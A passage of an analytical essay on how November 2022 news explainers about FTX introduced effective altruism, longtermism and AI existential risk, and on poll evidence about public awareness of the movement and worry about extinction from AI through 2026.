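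Unlike the other writers, Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, could assume his readers were interested in AI, because they had chosen to get his weekly newsletter about it, Eye on AI. That let him spend several paragraphs on definitions. The fullest explanation in the sample therefore probably reached many readers who already knew something about the subject, while people who came for news of the missing money were more likely to see a single clause. Even Kahn wrote about AI safety as something the scandal might damage, warning that it could lose funding and recruits if effective altruism fell into disrepute.

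### Errors and compressions

The most damaging simplification was about effective altruism itself. According to Vice, the movement holds that the best way to do good is "to become as rich and powerful as possible right now". That is a hostile description of earning to give, one of several careers effective altruists recommend, and it fits Bankman-Fried far better than someone who donates a tenth of an ordinary salary or works for a malaria charity. This summary comes in the second paragraph. Ongweso gave a better account later in the article, tracing the movement to Singer's argument about helping the poor. The Week's subtitle similarly described the philosophy as seeking a better world "through the pursuit of wealth".

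Vice also blurred the strong and mild versions of longtermism. It first defined protecting the far future as "the greatest good you can do", which is the strong version, and only several paragraphs later quoted MacAskill's milder view that the long-term future is *a* key priority. The Week copied the first definition and left out the second, so its readers saw only the more extreme view. Secondary explainers like this can spread a simplification well beyond the original article, and they usually drop the original writer's caveats.

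Inside Philanthropy reported that the Future Fund supported "AI ethics". This was probably a mistake for AI safety, the fund's stated interest. Readers who knew about the quarrel Kahn described would have thought the fund was supporting the opposing side.

Kahn made mistakes too. His newsletter claimed that effective altruists tended to put money into existential risks above all others. Benjamin Todd's estimates, which Inside Philanthropy reported, show something else:

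| Cause | Share of effective altruist giving |
|---|---|
| Global health | 44% |
| Farm animals and animal welfare | 13% |
| Biosecurity | 10% |
| Risks from AI | 10% |
| Near-term US policy | 8% |

Todd made these estimates in 2021, before the Future Fund existed, so they understate the share going to existential risks in 2022. Even so, global health had been receiving more than twice as much as biosecurity and AI combined. In his article the day before, Kahn wrote that the movement's adherents pledge to give away as much of their wealth as they can. Matthews, who has taken the best-known pledge, described it in Vox as a promise to give away 10% of one's income.

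Other errors were smaller but suggest how unfamiliar the subject was. The New Republic placed the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre for existential risks, at Cambridge instead of Oxford. It also credited MacAskill with a statement that Fortune traced to Max Dalton, the executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Vice reported that the Future Fund had helped fund Future Perfect, Vox's section inspired by effective altruism, but according to Vox the money came from Building a Stronger Future, the Bankman-Fried family's foundation.

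### What the defenders said

Effective altruists who spoke to the press mostly tried to separate their movement from the fraud. In a statement that the Centre for Effective Altruism sent to Kahn through a crisis communications firm, Dalton said that anyone who lied to customers was not acting on the movement's principles. MacAskill wrote on Twitter that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means. Evan Hubinger, whom Blockworks' *Ineffective Altruist* called an "effective altruism follower", said that "we" never support fraud.

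The written record was more complicated than these statements. In a 2017 essay that Vice quoted, MacAskill and Todd rejected becoming a banker and committing fraud to raise money for charity. But they allowed that, in exceptional circumstances, it might be right to take a harmful job if its benefits were far larger than its harms, for example 100 times larger. Kahn noticed that the passages MacAskill cited in his defence warned against doing harm for the greater good partly because the bad publicity would hurt the cause. Someone who accepts only that reason might still commit fraud if they expected never to be caught.

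Readers learned nothing about AI from any of this. Reporters asked the defenders about the scandal, so the movement's most quotable members talked about honesty. Meanwhile, critics of longtermism kept describing the fear of AI in their own words.

Inside Philanthropy complained that much of the coverage had missed the difference between longtermism and effective altruism's older work on global health. GiveWell had directed $529 million to its recommended charities in 2021, more than double the year before, and the magazine saw no evidence that donors would now stop funding malaria and deworming programmes. This defence helps effective altruism more than it helps AI safety, because it protects the global health work by treating longtermism, including its concern about AI, as the part of the movement in trouble.

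In Vox, Matthews distinguished preventing extinction from longtermism. He wrote that nearly everyone agrees human extinction would be bad, and that no one needs the "moral math" to think so. Longtermists' money had mostly funded work on specific threats that could kill billions of people, and he suggested that funders describe their priorities in those terms. This answers critics who objected to weighing living people against unborn ones. He granted that it was "fair and necessary" to dispute the empirical assumptions behind the spending, and in the case of AI, those assumptions matter most.

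Matthews described himself as an effective altruist and disclosed that Bankman-Fried's family foundation had awarded Future Perfect $200,000 for a reporting project, which was by then on pause. The grant is a poor explanation for his views, because he had supported the movement for years and the same article blames its culture for enabling Bankman-Fried. But his was the most sympathetic explainer in the sample, and a suspicious reader could take the disclosure as a reason to discount his defence of Bankman-Fried's causes.

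## Was this the public's first exposure to AI existential risk?

Reporters who explained effective altruism in November 2022 assumed that their readers had never heard of it, and they were right about nearly all of them. The fear of machines wiping out humanity was much better known. Cinema audiences had seen them try many times, and Stephen Hawking had warned about it on the BBC eight years earlier. Whether the FTX coverage was a first exposure therefore depends on what the reader was being exposed to:

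- the idea that AI might destroy humanity
- the movement concerned with it, meaning effective altruism and especially its longtermists
- the organisations that work on the danger
- the money behind them, including Bankman-Fried's

Pollsters have asked many times about AI existential risk and the movement, and they have also asked about some of the organisations. They seem never to have asked whether people knew where the funding came from.

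### The idea

Most people probably first encountered the idea in science fiction. When Stephen Hawking warned about AI in December 2014, the news agency AFP (2014) compared his warning to the "Terminator" films. CBS News asked Americans where they would hide from a robot army, and 32% chose the nearest military base, 19% their church or synagogue, and 3% Hawking's house. The last option is a joke that only makes sense to people who know both the films and Hawking's warning.

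Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had spoken out a few weeks before Hawking, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that October. He called AI probably the biggest existential threat to humanity and asked for regulation. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, quoted his comparison of AI developers to the man in horror stories who is sure he can control the demon. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a longer version of the remark, which included Musk's hedge, "If I had to guess". So academics who studied extinction were already publicising the danger from AI in 2014.

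Hawking gave his warning when asked about the software he used to speak. He said that full AI could end the human race because it would redesign itself faster and faster, and people, who evolve slowly, couldn't compete. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time". Hawking didn't explain why the machine's aims would conflict with ours. But BBC readers in 2014 got a reason to worry and a sceptic's reply, which is more than most FTX explainers gave their readers in 2022.

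*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined how often newspaper readers came across the idea, using more than three million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016. Fast and Horvitz extracted the about 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three online workers to label each one. One label was for people losing control of powerful AI, with the film "Ex Machina" and Skynet, the computer system in the Terminator films, as examples.

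The study found only 231 mentions of this fear in 30 years, or fewer than eight a year in a newspaper that published about 100,000 articles annually. The true number may be lower, because the study counted a paragraph if just one of the three workers applied the label. When the same rule was tested on a different label, for military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected were mislabeled.

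The fear was becoming more common, though. The share of AI articles that mentioned it more than tripled after the 1980s, and the total number of AI articles rose sharply from 2009. That year the Times reported that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. In 2015 it explained what worried Musk and Hawking. A regular reader could still have missed this coverage, and the paper published two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones. Fast and Horvitz found a similar increase in comments expressing the fear on Reddit, a large online forum, between 2010 and 2015.

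Opinion polls reached people who didn't read the Times. In the spring of 2015, Monmouth University asked 1,005 American adults by telephone how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Of these, 44% said they were very worried (16%) or somewhat worried (28%).

These answers are weaker evidence of earlier exposure than they look, because the question introduces the idea. Of the adults Monmouth polled, 30% had never heard the term "artificial intelligence", and the interviewers defined it before asking anything else. People who had heard nothing about recent developments in AI were about as worried (47%) as people who had heard a lot (44%). Some respondents must have formed their opinion during the call. But even if everyone who didn't know the term was worried, at least 14% of adults (44% minus 30%) both knew it and were worried.

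In a different poll, YouGov had asked Americans about Hawking's prediction soon after he made it. According to *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead to the end of the human race*, 27% thought AI would probably end humanity and 50% thought it probably wouldn't.

In 2016 polls, many Britons agreed that AI was a threat to humanity when asked about it directly, but few ranked it among the main dangers. In a British Science Association survey, 36% agreed that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). When a pollster asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 5% chose robots or AI, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat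 to human survival* (2023).

*Scary Robots*, a British study by Cave and Coughlan, also asked a nationally representative sample which of four hopeful and four frightening stories about AI they already knew, which is closer to a measure of exposure. The stories about automation were the best known, followed by the idea of AI becoming more powerful than humans. A quarter of the respondents thought that AI meant robots, so films may have been the source of much of what they knew.

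The most detailed American survey from before the FTX collapse came from researchers close to longtermism. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had the polling company YouGov survey 2,000 adults for the Center for the Governance of AI. According to its *Executive summary*, the centre was then part of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Zhang and Dafoe asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human.

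The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, published in 2019, reports that 34% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence to harm humanity in the long run, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. About 26% expected it to be good for humanity, and 18% didn't know. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Respondents were again reacting to an idea in the question, but they didn't think the technology was centuries away.

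This evidence makes it very unlikely that most adults first heard of AI destroying humanity from a story about FTX. Probably far fewer had heard the argument that engineers may be unable to give a very capable system the aims they intend. The Terminator films aren't about that problem, Musk's comparison of AI to summoning a demon doesn't explain it, and the explainers mostly left it out.

### The movement

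Effective altruism was much less familiar, although some polls seem to suggest otherwise. In early October 2023, as Bankman-Fried's trial was starting, YouGov (2023) asked 1,000 Americans whether they were familiar with it, and 22% said yes. In YouGov's *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth* (2022), a poll taken a week after the bankruptcy, 28% said yes to the same question. The United States has about 260 million adults, so even the lower figure would mean that more than 50 million knew the movement.

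The November 2022 poll gives reason to doubt this. Only 17% of respondents had heard a lot about FTX's bankruptcy, and 41% had heard nothing. It is unlikely that more people were familiar with Bankman-Fried's philosophy of giving than had closely followed his company's collapse.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the effective altruism movement, has tried to find out how many such claims are true. Its first large survey was in April 2022, seven months before FTX failed, with 6,130 American adults recruited online and weighted to represent the population. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes how it got from claimed awareness to checked awareness:

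1. Respondents chose the terms they had heard of from a long list. It contained 19 unrelated items, so that nothing would hint at the subject of the survey.
2. Those who chose "effective altruism" rated their own understanding of it, explained it in their own words and said where they had come across it.
3. Two researchers graded the explanations without seeing the respondents' age, sex or education. To pass the permissive standard, an explanation had to make it probable that the person knew the movement. The stringent standard required something people would be very unlikely to guess, such as using evidence to work out how a donation or career can do the most good.
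4. At the end, all respondents saw a list of invented people. The analysis left out the 5% or so who claimed to have heard of one.

In that survey, 19% of respondents claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 6.7% passed the permissive check and 2.6% the stringent one. The permissive figure is probably too high, because many respondents gave a decent definition and then admitted they had worked it out from the words "effective" and "altruism".

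Even the stringent check let through some people it shouldn't have. The list of terms included "gastronomic realism", a phrase almost nobody would have come across. In the whole sample, 2.8% claimed to know it, compared with 10.4% of those who passed the check. Rethink Priorities suspected that some of them had looked up effective altruism before explaining it. Excluding everyone who claimed to know gastronomic realism would lower the checked figures by roughly a tenth.

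The checks can also miss people who were exposed to the movement. Someone who read an article about Bankman-Fried's philanthropy and forgot the details a month later would fail them. Checked awareness therefore measures what people remember, and more people must have seen the movement mentioned at some point than passed the checks.

Rethink Priorities repeated the survey several times after the collapse. On 6 October 2023, the week of the YouGov poll, 16% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, about 3% passed a looser check and about 1% passed a stricter one. Its *Pulse* survey of 4,890 adults between July and September 2024 found that 12% claimed to have heard of it and 1–2% passed the looser check. The next *Pulse* survey, of about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025, gave almost the same result and appears to be the latest published.

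| Survey | Claimed awareness | Permissive check | Stringent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| YouGov, November 2022 | 28% | None | None |
| YouGov, October 2023 | 22% | None | None |
| Rethink Priorities, October 2023 | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| Rethink Priorities, July to September 2024 | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |
| Rethink Priorities, February to April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% |

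The two organisations' results are closer than they first appear. YouGov's 22% and Rethink Priorities' 16% from October 2023 both measure how many people say they know of effective altruism, and their margins of error overlap. YouGov also asked about effective altruism directly, which may lead people to say yes to avoid looking ignorant, while Rethink Priorities included it in a long list. The share falls much more when people are asked to explain what they say they know.

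In 2025, 8% of adults told Rethink Priorities they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term it had made up. If the same share falsely claimed to have heard of effective altruism, only about 4% really had (12% minus 8%). The true figure could well be lower, because some phrases attract more false claims than others. In the same survey, 21% said they knew "effective giving", but most of them had probably just recognised two ordinary words. Only 5% said they knew "longtermism", fewer than for the invented term, so the survey is no evidence that more than a tiny number of Americans knew the word two and a half years after the explainers defined it.

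These surveys show no rise in awareness after FTX failed. The fall from 2.6% to about 1% on the stringent check is weak evidence of a real decline, because Rethink Priorities thought its 2022 figure was inflated, and the later surveys asked for an explanation only from people who said they had at least a basic understanding. In the Pulse surveys, an answer that mentioned a scandal or a controversial person linked to the movement could pass the stringent check, so the 1% could include people who knew effective altruism only as Bankman-Fried's philosophy.

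For the looser check in October 2023, Rethink Priorities gave a range of 1.7% to 4.4%, or about 4 million to 11 million adults. With a range that wide, the survey could easily have missed a million or two Americans learning about effective altruism from the explainers. The surveys can rule out that a large part of the public learned about the movement from FTX and remembered it.

Rethink Priorities has an interest in the results because it belongs to the movement it is measuring. After a scandal, effective altruists would be comforted to hear that hardly anyone has noticed them. Researchers also grade the explanations by hand, which leaves room for judgement. But Rethink Priorities had already reported low awareness in 2022, when the movement was trying to grow and the finding was disappointing. It also publishes the higher figures for claimed awareness, which are close enough to YouGov's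 to suggest that its samples aren't unusual.

### How many people connected it with FTX

University students are a better group to check for an effect, because effective altruists recruit on campuses. Between November 2022 and February 2023, when the scandal was fresh, interviewers asked students what effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it. According to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, only 13 of the 233 students who had encountered the movement (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried.

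Few of these students said they had discovered effective altruism through the scandal. The 13 may include some who already knew the movement and mentioned FTX because it was in the news. But a student who answered "an article online" might have been thinking of an article about FTX. Other surveys by Rethink Priorities found that about 99% of adults who were aware of effective altruism didn't mention FTX.

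The 2024 survey suggests a stronger connection among the few people who could show that they knew the movement. Nine of the 4,890 respondents mentioned FTX when they explained what effective altruism was. Fewer than 1% of American adults passed the stringent check, which would be fewer than 50 people in a sample of that size, so the nine could be around a fifth of those who passed. This is a rough calculation, because the 1% is a weighted estimate and the nine is a simple count. Rethink Priorities thought that FTX might be "the only lens" through which some people had encountered the movement. That seems likely for a few of the nine, although they did not have to say whether they had heard of effective altruism before the collapse.

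### The organisations and the money

Most of the movement's organisations were obscure before the collapse and still were in 2025. Rethink Priorities asked about several of the same ones both times. It counted people who said they had heard of an organisation without checking what they knew, so true awareness is probably lower.

| Name | April 2022 | February to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | 7.8% | 6% |
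| Giving What We Can, which promotes a pledge to donate 10% of income | 4.1% | Under 3% |
| Open Philanthropy | 3.6% | 4% |
| 80,000 Hours | 1.3% | About 1% |
| William MacAskill | 2.1% | 1–2% |

Even after the coverage of MacAskill's book and of FTX, about as many Americans recognised his name in 2025 as recognised an invented one. Nick Bostrom, whose work on superintelligence some of the explainers mentioned, was no better recognised.

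None of the organisations in the table works only on AI. Groups that do, such as the Center for AI Safety, were probably no better known than GiveWell in 2022, though this is a guess. OpenAI is the exception among organisations linked to AI risk, as 62% of adults had heard of it in 2025. Rethink Priorities counts OpenAI as related to effective altruism because the movement has links with AI safety and some OpenAI board members were reportedly motivated by effective altruist principles. OpenAI's fame surely comes from ChatGPT. Monmouth University (2023) found that 60% of Americans had heard of products like ChatGPT by January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release.

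FTX reached a much larger audience than effective altruism did. In November 2022, 59% of Americans had heard at least a little about its bankruptcy, according to YouGov, and in October 2023 about half had heard of Bankman-Fried's trial, though only 12% had heard a lot. In a 2025 Rethink Priorities survey, just 16% claimed to have heard of FTX and 20% of Bankman-Fried. Forgetting must explain some of the drop, but the questions also differed. YouGov described FTX as a cryptocurrency exchange that had recently gone bankrupt, while Rethink Priorities asked people to pick out the names they recognised.

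Far fewer people could have learned that FTX's founder was funding work on AI safety. A short report on the missing billions could leave out his philanthropy, and some longer pieces described it without mentioning AI. Even if only the 17% who had heard a lot about the bankruptcy were likely to have read further, that is about 44 million adults, and there is no good way to estimate how many of them read about AI.

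Readers who learned from the coverage that the FTX Future Fund had paid for AI safety work almost certainly hadn't known it before. The fund was less than nine months old when FTX collapsed in November 2022, and until then the people most likely to know about it were its applicants, its recipients and readers of articles about longtermism. Few people had heard of Open Philanthropy, which had also been paying for AI safety work.

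### Readers, reporters and officials

The premise that the explainers introduced people to AI existential risk is therefore wrong for the public at large. Most people had already come across some version of the idea, and most never learned about the movement or didn't remember it. The premise fits people who read past the news of the missing money. They would often have been learning for the first time about the movement, its organisations and their donors, and finding out that a philanthropic cause existed to address a fear they knew from films and celebrities.

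This conclusion about readers is an inference, because the surveys didn't ask people which articles they had read. It rests on how few people had heard of the movement beforehand, even among the well educated. In April 2022, 11.7% of Americans with a graduate degree passed Rethink Priorities' permissive check for awareness of effective altruism, compared with 3.7% of those who had only finished high school. Even if everyone who read the explainers had a graduate degree, almost nine in ten would have been new to effective altruism that spring. Publicity for MacAskill's book may have reached some of them over the summer. Regular readers of Vox's Future Perfect section are an exception.

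Reporters varied more in how much they already knew. Kahn knew the field well, but the errors in some of the other explainers suggest their writers were new to it. A cryptocurrency or business reporter had little reason to read about longtermism before Bankman-Fried lost his fortune.

There is even less evidence about government officials. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* mentions claims that people who work in policy were "unusually spooked" by the scandal, but one of its authors suspected that effective altruists in policy were overestimating how much outsiders cared. Officials who were alarmed by FTX may also have already heard of AI risk. Some who had never dealt with AI probably did first encounter the movement through the collapse, since officials follow the news closely and some had to deal with the bankruptcy, but nobody seems to have asked them.

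## Did the link to FTX change public opinion?

News of what Bankman-Fried had been funding might have led readers to dislike effective altruism, worry less about AI, or both. These effects need separate evidence, because people can fear AI without liking effective altruism or having heard of it. Among the few Americans who know of effective altruism, those who also know of FTX like the movement less. Worry about AI has grown since FTX collapsed in November 2022, but so much else has happened that polls can't isolate the scandal's effect.

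### Opinion of effective altruism

Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults in early 2025. Among those who could show that they knew of effective altruism, 65–70% felt at least slightly positive about it, while 20–28% felt negative. There had been no reliable change in these figures since 2024.

Among people who passed the stringent check of their knowledge, those who had heard of FTX rated the movement lower than those who hadn't, at 4.4 on average against 5.6. If knowing of FTX were unrelated to the ratings, a gap of at least 1.2 points would turn up by chance about eight times in a thousand (p = .008). The gap was similar among those who passed the permissive check (4.5 against 5.5). If the scale ran from 1 to 7, as in other Rethink Priorities surveys, even people who knew of FTX rated the movement slightly above neutral on average.

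Rethink Priorities had also found a gap in early 2023. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* reports that people who knew of FTX rated effective altruism an average of 1.5 standard deviations lower than people who didn't (d = −1.5). The standard deviation measures how much individual ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who knew of FTX liked effective altruism less than about 93% of those who didn't. The estimate came with "large uncertainty" because so few people knew of both FTX and effective altruism. Across everyone who knew of the movement, attitudes stayed positive after the collapse and may even have improved.

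The 2025 result also rests on few people. Rethink Priorities divided roughly 56 respondents (1% of 5,600) into two groups, so a handful with strong opinions could have changed the size of the gap considerably.

Even a precisely measured gap wouldn't show that FTX caused the lower ratings. Rethink Priorities compared different people at a single point in time, and those who still recognised FTX in 2025 probably followed technology and finance more closely than those who didn't. They would also have come across other criticism of effective altruism, such as the complaint that it suits billionaires. Some may have already disliked the movement and remembered FTX because it confirmed their opinion. People who knew of effective altruism but not FTX may well have been recent recruits, who would naturally rate the movement highly.

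The comparison could also understate the damage. A person who had never heard of FTX might have picked up a low opinion of effective altruism from a friend who had. The scandal would then have lowered ratings in both groups, and the gap between them would show only part of the effect.

The evidence about effective altruists themselves is better, because Rethink Priorities could compare the same people's satisfaction with the movement before and after the collapse. Of the 951 who gave both ratings, 43% were less satisfied afterwards, 53% were unchanged and 4% were more satisfied. Two-thirds of the ratings that fell dropped by only one point on a ten-point scale, and average satisfaction remained at about 7.5. But over 30% of those surveyed in December 2022 had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, probably because of FTX, since it is hard to think of anything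 else that could have done this so quickly.

Most Americans had no opinion of effective altruism for the scandal to change. Rethink Priorities therefore gave people who hadn't heard of the movement a short description of it, which named AI as one of the long-term risks it works on. In 2025, 57% responded positively, 36% neutrally and 7% negatively. The response was slightly less positive than in 2024, especially among Republicans. FTX probably didn't cause that drop, since these people didn't know the movement's name and fewer Americans recognised FTX than the year before.

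### How far the average could have moved

The largest effect these figures allow is a drop of 0.012 to 0.024 points in the average adult's rating (1.2 multiplied by 1% or 2%). This assumes that 1–2% of adults know of effective altruism, that all of them have heard of FTX, and that the scandal lowered each one's rating by the full 1.2 points. The true effect through this group is probably smaller, because some people who know the movement have never heard of FTX and other things may explain part of the gap.

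No ordinary survey could detect a drop as small as 0.02 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, a pollster would need to survey roughly 90,000 people before the scandal and another 90,000 after it to have a good chance of detecting the drop.

The estimate misses people who connect Bankman-Fried with AI safety but don't know the term "effective altruism". Someone might remember only that the man who stole from his customers also worried about the dangers of AI. They would fail any test of whether they knew the movement, but they might trust the next person who warned them about AI a little less. If one in ten of the 17% of Americans who had heard a lot about the bankruptcy made this connection and became 1.2 points more negative, the average would fall by another 0.02 points. The one in ten is a guess, but even if all 17% reacted this way, the average would fall by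 only 0.2 points.

An average also gives senators, newspaper editors and major donors no more weight than anyone else. If FTX made a few dozen of these people unwilling to listen to anyone connected with effective altruism, it could have affected legislation or news coverage without changing the average. The only evidence here about any of these groups concerns donors, and it is anecdotal. Fundraisers reported in 2023 that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding the movement's expansion, while a few others gave more to make up for the lost FTX money. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* gave a "best guess" that fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered. If so, donors distinguished the causes from the movement better than the explainers did.

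### Polls on extinction from AI

Monmouth University is one of the few pollsters to have asked the same question about extinction before and after FTX failed. In late January 2023, 11 weeks after the bankruptcy, it found that 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. The share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%. The combined margin of error for the two polls is about 6.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But the polls were nearly eight years apart, and the increase could have happened at any time between them.

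The Pew Research Center's surveys were much closer together, and asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls updated into 2024, puts the share who were more concerned at 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. Pew carried out the 2022 survey in mid-December, about a month after the bankruptcy and two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. If news about Bankman-Fried had noticeably changed how Americans felt about AI, that survey should have shown it. The large increase came later, as people heard about and began using the new chatbots. However, Pew's question covers jobs and privacy as well as catastrophe, so it could miss a change in worry about extinction alone.

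YouGov has asked about extinction more often, but its series began in April 2023, so there is no earlier figure to compare. It asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Critics objected that earlier questions in the poll, one of which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", might have alarmed people. In response, YouGov polled 1,000 people without those questions and let them say that extinction by AI was impossible. Again, 46% were concerned.

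AI came fifth among the nine possible causes of extinction in the new poll. More people were concerned about nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). Before YouGov mentioned any causes, only 43% had said they were concerned about human extinction in general, which is fewer than were concerned about extinction by AI. Extinction in general includes extinction by AI, so naming a danger seems to make people more worried about it.

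People can also be concerned about extinction from AI while thinking it very unlikely, because the outcome would be so bad. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that only 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within 50 years.

Estimates of the probability of extinction varied even more. In March 2023 the polling company Public First gave people six options for the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century, and the median answer was 1%. That June, Rethink Priorities asked for the probability by 2100 and got a median of 15%. Both figures are in AI Impacts' list. The difference suggests that many people had no firm estimate and took cues from the question.

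Even the pattern by age differs between pollsters. Monmouth University, which polled by telephone, found in January 2023 that 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried about AI threatening human existence, compared with 46% of those under 35. In April, YouGov found online that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, but only 30% of those 65 and over. Opinion among young and old people can't have reversed in ten weeks. If a different method can reverse a result this large, comparing one pollster's figure from before November 2022 with another's from afterwards would show very little about FTX's effect on public opinion.

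Concern in YouGov's series fell from 43% in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) to 37% in March 2025, then returned to 43% by June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% from a late 2024 survey with almost the same wording, so the low point probably wasn't a fluke in a single poll.

In September 2026 Public First asked 2,064 adults, for Politico, how great a risk there was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate, which gives the widely quoted 63% who saw at least a moderate risk. The share falls to 37% without "moderate", a vague word that people may choose when they are unsure. 48% of respondents wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue.

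Other questions from 2026 produced both higher and lower figures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that summer, only 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and just 6% counted AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). So most Americans say AI might be extremely dangerous, but far fewer expect it to kill everyone, and very few treat it as a political priority.

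| Date | Pollster | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2015 | Monmouth University | Worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence | 44% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University | Same | 55% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| November 2023 | YouGov | Same | 43% |
| March 2025 | YouGov | Same | 37% |
| June 2025 | YouGov | Same | 43% |
| September 2026 | Public First, for Politico | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
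| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

### Separating FTX from everything else

Worry about AI rose after FTX failed, but it might have risen even more without the scandal. If the scandal reduced worry, it did so by less than other factors increased it.

A rough calculation suggests that any effect of the FTX link on public worry about AI was much smaller than polls could detect. At most 2% of adults knew of effective altruism, and about 44% were worried about AI in 2015. If everyone who belonged to both groups had stopped worrying because of FTX, the share of worried Americans would have fallen by less than one percentage point (2% of 44% is 0.9%). Monmouth's January 2023 poll had a margin of error of almost six points.

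ChatGPT reached far more people than news of the link between FTX and AI risk. Most Americans had heard of it or similar products by January 2023, and they could try it themselves. YouGov found in April 2023 that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Using the tools may not have caused the concern, since frequent users are often young and YouGov's younger respondents were more concerned in general. Researchers who study attitudes to AI have also concentrated on ChatGPT. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) describes matched surveys from 2021 and 2023, which found that Americans had become more confident in AI's abilities. The university singled out ChatGPT as the most notable development between the two surveys.

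YouGov's figure fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% on 20 November, less than three weeks after Bankman-Fried's conviction. This small drop is consistent with the trial having discredited the fear of AI, but it could be partly chance. Concern fell twice as far over the following 16 months, when FTX was in the news much less. It then rose again, without any news that might have restored Bankman-Fried's reputation. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes to AI in general had improved for two years before they cooled in 2026. People who were getting used to AI would probably also worry less about extinction, which explains the fall in YouGov's figures better than FTX does.

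The political pattern doesn't fit an FTX effect either. Bankman-Fried was well known as a donor to Democrats, so conservatives had the most reason to turn against his causes. But in 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, well after the scandal, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

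By the autumn of 2026, Bankman-Fried's opinion of AI could hardly matter much, because people had more immediate reasons to worry and were hearing the same fear from the companies building it. Quinnipiac University conducted its poll after warnings about rogue AI agents. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. About half of the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26% thought it was marketing. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view in October.

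### Longtermism, AI safety and other labels

Even without the fraud, the explainers may have hurt the case for AI safety by introducing it through longtermism. In three pilot studies that didn't mention FTX, Rethink Priorities asked people to rate how much they liked these ideas on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal".

The first study gave about 1,400 American adults descriptions of eight causes without naming them. For each cause, Rethink Priorities randomly assigned each person a moderate or a more controversial description. The moderate description for AI was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, while the more controversial one was about preventing threats that could lead to human extinction. People generally liked causes less when they saw the more controversial description. The difference was large for factory farming and for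 the welfare of possible conscious AI systems, but there was almost none for pandemics or climate change.

The second study randomly divided about 2,100 American adults into three groups. One group of 690 rated only names, such as "effective altruism", "existential risk reduction" and "longtermism", while 696 people rated only descriptions and 710 rated both together. Longtermism did poorly in all three groups. When people chose their favourite and least favourite items, they picked it most often as their least favourite and least often as their favourite. People who saw only the description disliked the idea too, so an unfamiliar or ugly word can't be the whole reason.

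The description of longtermism mentioned effects "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while the description of existential risk reduction listed concrete threats, including pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous technology. So people may have been reacting to how abstract longtermism sounded, and they might have responded more favorably to a description with more examples.

The third study compared AI safety directly with the broader ideas by asking about 1,200 British adults to rate all of them, each presented with its name and description. AI safety did about as well as pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction (reducing the risk of disasters such as pandemics and nuclear war). Effective altruism, effective giving (using evidence to choose charities) and action on climate change were slightly less popular, and longtermism was far less popular.

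| Item | Average rating | Share expected to prefer AI safety |
|---|---|---|
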